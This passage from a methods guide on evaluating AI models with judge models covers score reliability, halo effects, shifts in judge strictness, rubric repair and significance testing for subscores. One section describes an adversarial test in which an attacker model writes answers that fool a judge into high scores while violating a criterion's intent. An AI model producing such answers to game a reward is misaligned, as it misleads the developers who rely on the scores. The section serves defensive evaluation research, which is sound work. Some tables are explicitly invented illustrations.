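Choi and colleagues derive two checks from this model. *Wording variation*, which should be at most 0.10, measures how much the spread of quality among answers with the same score changes between versions. *Marginal reliability*, which should be at least 0.70, is the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty. The table shows two of their seven judges on the HelpSteer2 attributes.

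| Attribute | Gemini 2.5 Flash, wording variation | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reliability | GPT-4o, wording variation | GPT-4o, reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Correctness | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Complexity | 1.08 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Verbosity | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Gemini's complexity scores are reliable by the usual standard but very sensitive to how the instructions are worded. More detailed instructions often reduce this sensitivity. On a set of dialogues, they reduced the wording variation in GPT-4o's naturalness scores from 0.28 to 0.10. The wording check would miss a new wording that lowered every score by one point, because the same answers would still share a score and the wording variation would be zero. Developers should also compare the average scores.

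No judge reached a reliability of 0.70 on coherence. Choi and colleagues take a low value as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the answers differ. This objection seems especially relevant to coherence, because human annotators gave HelpSteer2's answers an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little variation to detect.

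People and models also find different cases hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared eight people with 17 small open models on 1,600 news summaries, each rated on four qualities. They measured difficulty by how far the ratings of each summary on each quality fell from the values their statistical model predicted. For only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the two groups' estimates of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.688, but the correlation between their measures of difficulty was only 0.092. In the full comparison, the models had particular trouble with consistency (whether a summary matched its source), while people had more trouble with coherence.

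The method partly explains the weak correlation. Cong and colleagues' model gives each summary a single value for quality, so a fluent but false summary looks hard to judge even if every rater agrees that it is fluent and false. Scores are split by skill to handle such answers, so developers should fit a separate model for each skill. Still, they shouldn't assume that the cases people disagree on are the ones a judge model will get wrong.

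### Flagging single verdicts

A judge with good average agreement will still get some verdicts wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a way to flag doubtful verdicts without human labels when a panel of judges chooses between two options. It uses three warning signs:

- **U**: the panel's average probability is close to 50%.
- **C**: individual judges are unsure, or confident in a verdict that the other judges' responses don't predict.
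- **S**: the probabilities shift when the options change places or the judging instructions change.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the risk score is

1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3)

In one case, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754. The risk score was therefore 1 − (0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246)^(1/3), or 0.79, and the panel's verdict was wrong. In another case, every judge chose the same wrong answer. A vote count would have shown no problem, but the case got a risk score of 0.967 because it was extremely sensitive to the order of the answers.

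Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 26.9% of the time on average. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, the error rate was 14.7%. A simpler measure, based only on how close the panel's average probability is to 50%, lowered the error rate to 17.4%. The simpler measure therefore provides most of the benefit of the full method, and a low risk score is far from a guarantee that a verdict is correct.

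Ba and colleagues tested choices between two options, not checklists, but the same warning signs should apply to yes/no items. A developer could judge each item with two models and two wordings, and have a person review any item on which the verdicts differ. The person should also check a random sample of the other items, because both models can give the same wrong verdict under both wordings. Deleting the doubtful verdicts is risky, since borderline answers may be the ones that training changed.

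### A minimum set of figures to report

Anyone reporting split scores should give at least the following figures. The examples come from the studies described above.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of answers, prompts and items per answer, and how much the scores vary | 180 answers to 13 questions, 10 items each, standard deviation 2.16 items (Zhu) |
| Items whose verdict changed when the same judge repeated them | 0.8% of 510 items over five runs (SWE Atlas) |
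| Agreement between judge models, for each pair | Kappa 0.74, 0.75 and 0.84 (SWE Atlas) |
| Agreement between the judge and each person | 89.5% and 87.0%, kappa 0.69 and 0.64 (BLUEX v2) |
| Agreement between people on the same items | 94.5%, kappa 0.82 (BLUEX v2) |
| Unmet items that the judge passed, with a 95% interval | 10.4% (5.5% to 15.5%) (Zhu) |
| Met items that the judge failed, with a 95% interval | 0.1% (0.0% to 0.3%) (Zhu) |

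Reports should give the share of items each judge passed alongside every kappa. The intervals should treat all answers to one prompt as a group, as Zhu's do, because those answers share the same items and often the same errors.

The two error rates determine how much of an improvement the judge will miss. If it passes a share f of unmet items and fails a share r of met ones, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − f − r. With Zhu's judge, a gain of 10 points would appear as about 9. This holds only if the error rates are the same for both models, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends checking whether they differ.

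Developers should calculate these figures for each subscore they plan to report, and for individual items that have enough labels. In Zhu's study, the judge made 25 of its 85 errors on five of the 130 items, so rewriting those five could remove more than a quarter of the errors.

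## Checking that each score measures what it names

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and adding more judge models may not reveal the mistake, because they often share it. On all seven graded sets in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, weighted kappa averaged 0.66 between two judges and 0.31 between a judge and the labels. To show that a factuality score measures factuality, a developer has to check that it changes when the facts change and stays the same when only something else changes.

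### How halo hides a change

Halo is a particular problem for split scores because it can undo the splitting. In the first section's example, training raised constraint following by one point and lowered conciseness by one point. Suppose the judge's score for each quality is a blend of that quality and the judge's general impression, which is the mean of the four qualities. The table shows what the developer would see if the impression made up half or all of each score.

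| What happened | Quality | True change | Half halo | Full halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint following improved, conciseness got worse | Constraint following | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| | Conciseness | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| | Each of the other two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only constraint following improved | Constraint following | +1 | +0.625 | +0.25 |
| | Each of the other three | 0 | +0.125 | +0.25 |

With a full halo effect, the judge's overall impression determines all four subscores. A gain in one quality and a loss in another then cancel within every subscore, as they do in the mean. If only one quality improves, all four subscores rise. The impression can also depend on something that isn't on the list. If training made the answers friendlier and the judge liked that, all four subscores could rise although none of the four qualities had improved.

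### Estimating halo in essay scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured halo in 12 judge models from four providers. Its author preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The judges scored each of 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, three times. Every essay gets up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000.

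Correlations between the raw subscores would exaggerate halo, since good writers tend to be good at several things. The study therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge, the difficulty of the competency and the repetition, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If a judge that gives an essay more than predicted for grammar also tends to give it more than predicted for argument, the remainders correlate. The study estimated halo as the average of these correlations, which was 0.26 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

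It is unclear whether the judges show more halo than trained people. In the preregistered comparison, the judges did slightly worse than people who had scored different essays, in English, on different traits. In a later check, judges and people scored the same traits on the same two sets of English essays. The judges' median halo was lower on both sets, at 0.19 against the two human raters' 0.36 and 0.47 on one, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. The change of analysis also raised the human figures, which had been between 0.00 and 0.26 in the first comparison. Halo estimates from different studies therefore shouldn't be compared, and the study leaves open who shows more halo.

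On 125 essays, scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median halo for six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. The benefit may be smaller for a judge that reasons about each item first, because these judges could write only 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per call, which left little room for reasoning. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, judging a whole list at once barely changed accuracy, but a judge's errors can become more alike across criteria even if its accuracy stays the same. A developer who plans to compare subscores should therefore try separate calls on a sample, even if the whole-list format is good enough for a total.

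### Strictness and changes of version

The 12 judges differed widely in strictness. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not see this difference. On the English essays, the strictest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, while two trained people differed by about 1%. A panel of 11 judges will have a wider range than a pair of people, but the standard deviation of the judges' strictness was still 8 to 15 times the human standard deviation.

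Strictness also changed whenever a newer model replaced an older one.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a developer graded a model with Sonnet 4.5, trained it, and graded the new version with Sonnet 4.6, the score would fall by 133 points even if training had no effect. The developer can correct for this by keeping the old answers and regrading them with the new judge. The old judge may no longer be available, since the provider cut off the study's access to Sonnet 4 partway through. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably took about 100 essays.

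Subtracting a constant doesn't always correct for strictness. On two of the four English essay sets, all 11 remaining judges were harsher relative to people on the stronger essays than on the weaker ones. A third set showed no pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Where the pattern holds, an improvement to answers that were already good will look smaller than it is.

### Subscores that collapse into one

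A set of subscores has *discriminant validity* if the scores for different qualities can be told apart. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. Four judge models compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict in the same call. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, so the five scores together provided little more information than one.

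The overlap may be partly real, since better models tend to be both more correct and more complete. The same may be true of HelpSteer's near-identical ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Feuer and colleagues reran the judges with one criterion at a time. The scores changed a lot, but the models kept the same order, which they take as a sign that scoring all the criteria in a single call hadn't caused the problem. This is weak evidence, because the order could stay the same even if separate calls made the criteria easier to tell apart, and separate calls did help in the essay study.

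Feuer and colleagues also checked whether a judge's overall verdict followed from its own scores on the five criteria. They fitted a formula that predicts the verdict from those scores, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between scores, and measured how much of the variation in verdicts it left unexplained.

| Judge | Variation in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26% |
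| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71–90% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow the rubric they are given, but some of the unexplained variation must be ordinary inconsistency. If only 70% of the variation in a judge's verdicts would recur in a second grading, no formula could be expected to explain more than that. Repeating the gradings would show how much of the unexplained variation comes from each cause. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into model ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They argue that the conversion hides the judges' incoherence, but combining hundreds of verdicts also removes random noise, as a rating is meant to do.

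All four judges are old, and a current judge may separate the criteria better. Repeating the tests takes little work, since they use only the subscores and verdicts that a developer already has.

### Clarifying contested items or removing them

*Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether a model could use disagreement among judges to find and repair ambiguous wording without human labels. Its main dataset was SummEval, in which experts rated news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Claude Opus 5.5 broke each rubric into short clauses, and five judges from three companies applied them to a sample of summaries. The model then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

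On 320 other summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the control clauses left it nearly unchanged at 0.572, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau) went from 0.501 to 0.494 after the contested clauses were rewritten, a difference well within chance. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.516, when the control clauses were rewritten instead.

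This is probably because disagreement shows that a clause has two readings, but not which one the experts meant. For example, "the summary is well organized" could mean that each sentence leads to the next, or that the most important news comes first. A model that picks one reading will make the judges more consistent, even if the experts meant the other.

The same procedure produced no clear effect on HealthBench or on a set of dialogues. But on HealthBench the model rewrote only five of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test cases, so an improvement would have been hard to see.

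*CalibratedRubric* used the same signal and did raise agreement with people. It estimates how consistently judges can apply an item with the formula

(1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + all answers judged)

and keeps the item if the result is at least 0.80. If three judges are unanimous on nine of ten answers, the item scores 10/12, or 0.83, and stays. If they are unanimous on eight, it scores 0.75 and goes. This cutoff produced the rise in kappa with JudgmentBench's attorneys mentioned earlier, from 0.604 to 0.743. A looser cutoff of 0.50 gave only 0.661.

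Rewriting a contested item keeps it in the score but may change its meaning, while removing it leaves the other items unchanged. The SummEval study scored the same summaries on the same four qualities before and after the rewriting, whereas CalibratedRubric's later figure excludes the removed items, which were probably the hardest. The studies also used different tasks and measures, so they don't show that removing items is generally better than rewriting them.

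Even on the legal answers, agreement among judges only weakly predicted agreement with the attorneys. An item's score on the formula had a correlation of 0.127 with how well the judges matched the attorneys on that item. On two sets of financial tasks, where a language model supplied the reference labels, the correlation was 0.56 and 0.59. The judges were also too lenient, passing 56% to 63% of the legal items when the attorneys passed 47%, and the filter did not fully remove this mismatch.

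A removed item may be the one that training targets, so it is better to use disagreement to find the ambiguous items and then ask a few people what those items mean. *Agreement Without Alignment* also suggests this.

### Searching for answers that fool the judge

A score can match people's judgments on ordinary answers but not on unusual ones. This matters most when developers use the score as a training reward, because training will favor any answer that scores well, including kinds nobody expected.

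Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, test reusable rubrics in four ways:

- **Structure.** Three models check whether each criterion covers one behavior, doesn't contradict itself, has a clear scope, and describes something a judge can observe and apply.
- **Reliability.** Several judges use the rubric, one judge repeats its verdicts, and the judges also score answers with reworded versions.
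- **Fit with preferences.** The rubric should apply to the prompts it is meant for and help a judge predict which answer people preferred.
- **Resistance to exploitation.** A model tries to write answers that score well while violating a criterion's intent.

The last test uses three models. An attacker reads the criterion and writes an answer to exploit it, and a judge scores that answer from 0 to 10. A verifier, which sees neither the score nor the attacker's strategy, decides whether the answer is genuine or an exploit. The *Verified Fool Rate* is the share of attempts that the judge scores at least 7 and the verifier labels as exploits. In one of the paper's examples, a store accepts returns of electronics only within 30 days. A fluent answer promises customers 60 days, and a judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give it a high score.

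The table compares the fool rate with agreement among judges for the researchers' own rubrics and for rubrics from three earlier methods (AgentEval, Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric).

| Rubrics | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| PReMISE, repaired without losing reliability | 0.52 | 36% |
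| PReMISE, repaired for resistance alone | 0.49 | 30% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI have almost the same agreement but very different fool rates, so a developer can't infer the fool rate from the agreement. A model repairs a criterion by reading the answers that fooled the judge and editing the criterion's text, for instance by adding a maximum score or a rule about what not to reward. A repaired criterion for the store could cap the score of any answer that states a term missing from the policy. The repairs that preserved reliability lowered the fool rate by about 10 points, but the judges' accuracy in predicting people's preferences stayed at about 65%.

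The absolute rates are uncertain. When people checked a sample of the answers that the verifier had flagged as exploits, a majority agreed in 72.7% of cases. If the same share held for all flagged answers, the confirmed rate would be about 34% before repair and 26% after. The verifier may also have missed some exploits, and a stronger attacker would probably find more.

### What rewording does

If a score reflects the answer, it shouldn't depend much on how the rubric is phrased. In Roy and colleagues' tests, scores from an original rubric and from its paraphrases had an average rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on where the rubric came from. The essay study compared the judges' strictness rankings under an original rubric and a reworded one. The two rankings had a tau of 0.89 in Portuguese but only 0.56 in English.

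The wording of a judge's instructions can also change how strict it is without changing its overall accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested ten reasoning models, partly on whether they could tell right from wrong answers to 600 questions. Detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy rarely changed. A developer who improves the judge's instructions halfway through a project should therefore regrade the earlier answers, even if accuracy is the same.

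Some judges also refuse to answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items on a relevance task, while another declined none. Rewording can change which items a judge declines, so *JudgeSense* recommends reporting the best and worst results possible given the missing verdicts.

A fixed checklist seems to make scores less sensitive to how a rubric is worded. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini the original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order, and a reworded version. Scores tended to shift less with their method, which first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, than with methods that put the rubric text directly into the judge's instructions. The advantage was smaller for short, clear rubrics.

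A judge's verdict should change when the meaning of a criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by using a small model to reverse the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, while keeping the answers the same. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answer, and in 32.2% when Llama had. The researchers conclude that the judge made little use of the criterion.

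That is probably true to some extent, but an answer can fail two opposite criteria. For example, an answer that doesn't mention a doctor fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor", so the judge should give the same verdict on each. The researchers checked their pairs by hand, but the published rates don't show how many were of this kind. Exact negations such as "does not recommend seeing a doctor" would make a cleaner test.

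Negated criteria also cause errors. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it *doesn't* ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer that contained only follow-up questions, correctly explained that the answer failed, and then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict. A safer item would be "Does the answer ask a follow-up question?", with the scoring program giving the point for a "no".

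### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct check on a subscore is to change one aspect of an answer and see which scores change. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied this check to judges' overall scores. GPT-4o Mini rewrote a model's answers so that each version broke one criterion, for instance by being repetitive or sarcastic. The judges penalized odd style heavily but were fairly lenient about major factual errors. FLASK's padding test was a similar check that changed only the answer's length.

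The same method works for subscores. The earlier prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old in at most 100 words and ending with a question. The developer collects about 50 answers to prompts like this and makes five edited copies of each. The invented numbers below show the average change in each subscore, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score that should fall is in bold.

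| Edit | Constraint following | Factuality | Readability | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword, changing nothing else | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Turn the final question into a statement | **−0.9** | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Replace a true claim with a false one | 0.0 | **−0.2** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Put the sentences in a confusing order | −0.5 | −0.6 | **−1.4** | −0.4 |
| Repeat a point, staying within 100 words | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | **−1.0** |

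The constraint score falls when a question is missing, as it should. The factuality score hardly falls when a claim is false, but it falls three times as much when the answer is badly organized, so it mostly measures something other than facts. Giving the judge a reference answer or scoring factuality in a separate call might fix this.

The harmless rewording in the first row shows how much scores move when nothing that should affect them has changed. If the change in a subscore has a standard deviation of 0.8 across answers, the average change over 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.11. The drops of 0.4 or more are then distinguishable from noise, but the drops of 0.1 are not.

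It is hard to change an answer in only one respect. In JudgmentBench, the better answers were nearly always longer, so it was unclear at first whether the attorneys were responding to quality or length. Edited answers should stay close to the original length unless the edit is meant to test length, and a person should check a sample of them for accidental changes. Some edits should change two scores. If the repeated point had pushed the answer past 100 words, a lower score for constraint following would have been correct. Before running the judge, the developer should write down which scores should change.

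The judge should score each copy without seeing the original, and the copies should come in random order. *JudgeSense* describes a problem caused by a fixed order. Its developers had rotated through pairs of instruction wordings in sequence while correct and incorrect answers alternated, so each pair of wordings predicted the right answer. A judge that always returned the same verdict would have seemed to react strongly to the wording.

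Edits should make answers better as well as worse, since developers usually want to measure improvement. In Skalnes and colleagues' experiment, model-written items detected damage much more readily than improvement. A developer could take answers that lack the closing question, add one, and check that only the constraint score rises. With a checklist, the developer could revise answers to satisfy one item they failed, then count how often that item's verdict changes and how often any other verdict does.

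The results also help interpret later scores. In the invented table, the confusing order lowered readability by 1.4 and factuality by 0.6. Suppose training raises readability by 0.7 and factuality by 0.3, and the judge reacts as strongly to better organization as to worse. Better organization alone would produce both gains, so the rise in factuality is no evidence that the model makes fewer false claims.

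## Testing whether one training method beat another

An overall score can hide the improvement a developer wanted, but a subscore can also rise by chance. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model with different methods, A and B, and hopes B will make the model better at following formatting instructions. Both copies answer the same 500 prompts, each with a checklist of eight items, two of them about format.

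| | Items per prompt | Method A | Method B | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 2 | 70% | 78% | +8.0 |
| Everything else | 6 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| **Pooled score** | **8** | **77.5%** | **79.5%** | **+2.0** |

Every list has the same length, so pooling the verdicts and averaging per prompt give the same score.

### How a weight shrinks a gain

If a criterion has weight α in the total score, a change of Δ on that criterion changes the total by αΔ. Two of the eight items test format, so α is 0.25 and an 8-point gain on format raises the total by 2 points. A judge that gives a single overall score also weights the criteria, without recording the weights, and shrinks gains in the same way.

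Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, prove a theorem about how much information this dilution costs. They use it to explain why their training method rewards one criterion at a time, but the algebra applies equally to evaluation. A judge compares two answers whose quality differs by Δ on the target criterion. If the judge considers only that criterion, the chance of preferring the first answer is

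p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β is how sharply the judge responds to a difference. If the judge considers everything, the chance is

p₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(αΔ + Z)))

where Z is the weighted sum of the differences on all the other criteria. The theorem compares the Fisher information in the two verdicts, which measures how precisely a verdict helps to estimate Δ:

information in an overall verdict / information in a criterion verdict = α² × p₂(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)]

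When both comparisons are close to even, the ratio is α². For format, that is 1/16, so a developer would need 16 overall verdicts to learn as much as from one verdict on format. With K equally weighted criteria, the ratio is 1/K².

The theorem assumes that both judges follow these formulas with the same β, that the weights are fixed and add up to 1, and that Z stays fixed. Motwani and colleagues point out that fixing Z makes the overall judge look better than it is, because in practice nobody can tell whether Δ or Z decided a verdict. Using the same β for both judges probably makes the overall judge look worse than it is. If a judge makes an independent random error on each of K equal criteria, the errors partly cancel in the total. The overall judgment then becomes sharper by a factor of √K, and the ratio is 1/K instead of 1/K². Dilution occurs under either assumption, but 1/K² is probably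 too pessimistic for a careful overall judge.

### Why 4,000 verdicts are not 4,000 observations

Whether a gain is convincing depends on its standard error, the typical size of the random error in it. Dividing the gain by its standard error gives z. If there were no real difference, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. The size of a gap alone shows little about whether the difference is real, and this applies to the gaps that Malaquias Junior and colleagues widened by filtering Prosa's items.

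Each method receives 4,000 verdicts, but verdicts on the same answer tend to pass or fail together, because one mistake can fail several items and an easy prompt makes all its items easier. If all eight verdicts on an answer always matched, the developer would have only 500 independent observations. A calculation that ignores this dependence gives the pooled gain a standard error of 0.9 points and a z of 2.2, which looks significant.

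Suppose any two verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of ρ. By the same formula as for overlapping items, the variance of the average over m items is then larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.1 for the pooled score, so the 4,000 verdicts carry as much information as about 1,290 independent ones. The variance of a single verdict averages about 0.17, which gives each method's pooled score a standard error of √(0.17 × 3.1 / 4,000), or 1.1 points. Multiplying by √2 gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference between two methods, and z falls to 1.2. For the two format items, the factor is 1.3, and the format gain has a standard error of 2.2 points and a z of 3.6.

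The format subscore gives strong evidence that B is better, but the pooled score gives no convincing evidence. The pooled score would need about 4,200 prompts, 8.4 times as many, to reach the same z as the format subscore. The factor would be 16 if both scores had the same standard error, but the pooled score's is smaller because it averages four times as many items per answer.

The effect of this adjustment varies between tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without adjusting for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Developers should therefore estimate the correlation from their own verdicts instead of assuming 0.3. Many apparently skip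 this step. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing the methods prompt by prompt

The calculation so far does not account for both methods having answered the same prompts. Subtracting A's score from B's on each prompt removes much of the variation in difficulty. The standard error of the gain is then the standard deviation of the 500 differences divided by √500. Because each prompt contributes a single number, this calculation also handles the correlation between items.

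When checklists vary in length and the developer pools the items, the arithmetic is more complicated, and Miller gives a formula for it. The developer can also repeatedly draw whole prompts at random, with replacement, and recompute the gain each time. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions in this way because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs paired and clustered comparisons from a table of item results.

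If the two methods' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of r and about the same variance, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − r). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired difference had about the same variance as one model's scores, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5. At that r, the format gain's z rises to 5.1, but the pooled gain's rises only to 1.8. The pooled gain would be significant if r were above about 0.6, which is plausible for two copies of the same model.

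Wang also separates two sources of noise. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions in the test, and *prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Adding questions reduces both, but averaging scores over several answers per question reduces only prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

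If it were exactly half in the format example, four answers per prompt would lower the paired standard errors by 37%. The table shows the effect of each step.

| Calculation | Pooled gain (2.0): standard error | z | Format gain (8.0): standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts treated as independent | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Allowing for correlated items | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
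| Also paired by prompt (r = 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Also averaging four answers per prompt | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

With four answers per prompt, even the pooled score detects the improvement, though it still doesn't show that format was responsible. There are also four times as many answers to generate and judge. Wang gives a real example from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model. A paired comparison with one answer per question gave a z of 1.7, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

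Setting the models' temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers. Miller warns that it changes how the models behave and can turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging can't remove. In one of his examples, the lowest achievable variance triples.

None of these standard errors includes variation between training runs. Training with method B again from another random seed would produce a slightly different model. Suppose each method's format score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 5.7 points from this source alone. The z for the format gain would fall to about 1.4, even though the evidence that this B model beats this A model is overwhelming. Comparing the methods, rather than two models, requires several runs of each. Motwani and colleagues, for example,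 averaged one of their main comparisons over five seeds.

### Testing many subscores

The more subscores a developer tests, the more likely one is to improve by luck. FLASK has 12 skills. If their scores were independent and none had really changed, the chance that at least one z would fall outside ±1.96 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. For 12 skills, each test has an error rate of 0.42%, and the threshold for z rises from 1.96 to about 2.9. The format gain passes even without pairing, with a z of 3.6, but a skill with a z of 2.5 would not. The correction is stricter than necessary when subscores overlap, because there are then fewer than 12 independent chances of a false positive. Holm's method, a slightly more powerful alternative, compares the largest z with the threshold for 12 tests,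 the next largest with the threshold for 11, and so on until one fails.

If the developer chose format as the only subscore to test before seeing any results, the threshold stays at 1.96. A developer who looks at 12 subscores and reports only the best one has still run 12 tests, so the threshold must be higher.

The developer also wants to know whether method B made anything else worse. The other six items show no change, but with pairing the 95% interval runs from −2.3 to +2.3 points, so a loss of 2 points would fit the data. "No significant loss" is therefore a weaker claim than "no loss", and a small, noisy test is the most likely to produce it. *A Calibrated Instrument* fixes equivalence bounds in advance, which set the largest change that still counts as no change. This result would support the claim that method B didn't harm the other items if the developer had set the bound at 3 points,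 but not if the bound were 1 point.

### When the pooled score is the stronger test

Splitting the score by skill makes a small gain harder to detect if it is spread across all the items. Suppose another method, C, raises the score on each of the eight items by 3 points, and the developer sorts the items into four skills with two items each.

| Score | Gain | z, paired | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
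| Pooled | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.96 |
| Format | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Each of the other three skills | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The improvement is statistically significant on the pooled score, but not on any of the four subscores once the threshold is adjusted for four tests. Weighting doesn't shrink the gain here because every item contributes the same 3 points, and the pooled score has the smallest standard error.

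The pooled score's standard error is about 72% of the format subscore's, so the pooled score is the stronger test whenever its gain is more than 72% of the format gain. If format rises by 8 points, the other items would have to rise by about 5 for the pooled score to be the stronger test. If all the subscores rise together, a halo effect could also explain the gain, and a larger z doesn't rule that out.

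### Whether a subscore adds anything to the total

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) proposes a way to decide whether to report separate marks for parts of a test, such as algebra and geometry. A test-taker's true subscore is the average they would get on that part over many equivalent tests. We can estimate it from the observed subscore, which is noisy because it comes from few items, or from the observed total, which is less noisy but also measures other things. The subscore adds value only if it gives the more accurate estimate.

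The measure of accuracy is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It compares an estimate's squared error with the error from giving everyone the average score. As *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* explains, the PRMSE of the observed subscore is simply its reliability. Dividing it by the total's PRMSE gives what *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025), a teaching guide, calls the value-added ratio:

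value-added ratio = subscore reliability / (c² × total reliability)

Here c is the correlation between the subscore and the total, corrected for noise in both. A ratio above 1 means the subscore adds value. These invented figures show how the ratio varies.

| Case | Subscore reliability | Total reliability | c | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, similar skills | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
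| Single answers, distinct skill | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Averages over many prompts, similar skills | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Subscores from short tests are often not reliable enough to be worth reporting. Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2018), in *Corrigendum*, cite an average reliability of 0.38 for subtests with about 19 items. In their own data from higher education, the total score had a PRMSE of 0.80 for both subtests, so a subtest would have needed a reliability above 0.80 to be worth reporting. A two-item format subscore will rarely be that reliable for a single answer, but its average over 500 prompts may easily be, as the last row of the table suggests. *IRT scoring procedures for TIMSS data* similarly applies the ratio to whole countries' results in an international school test.

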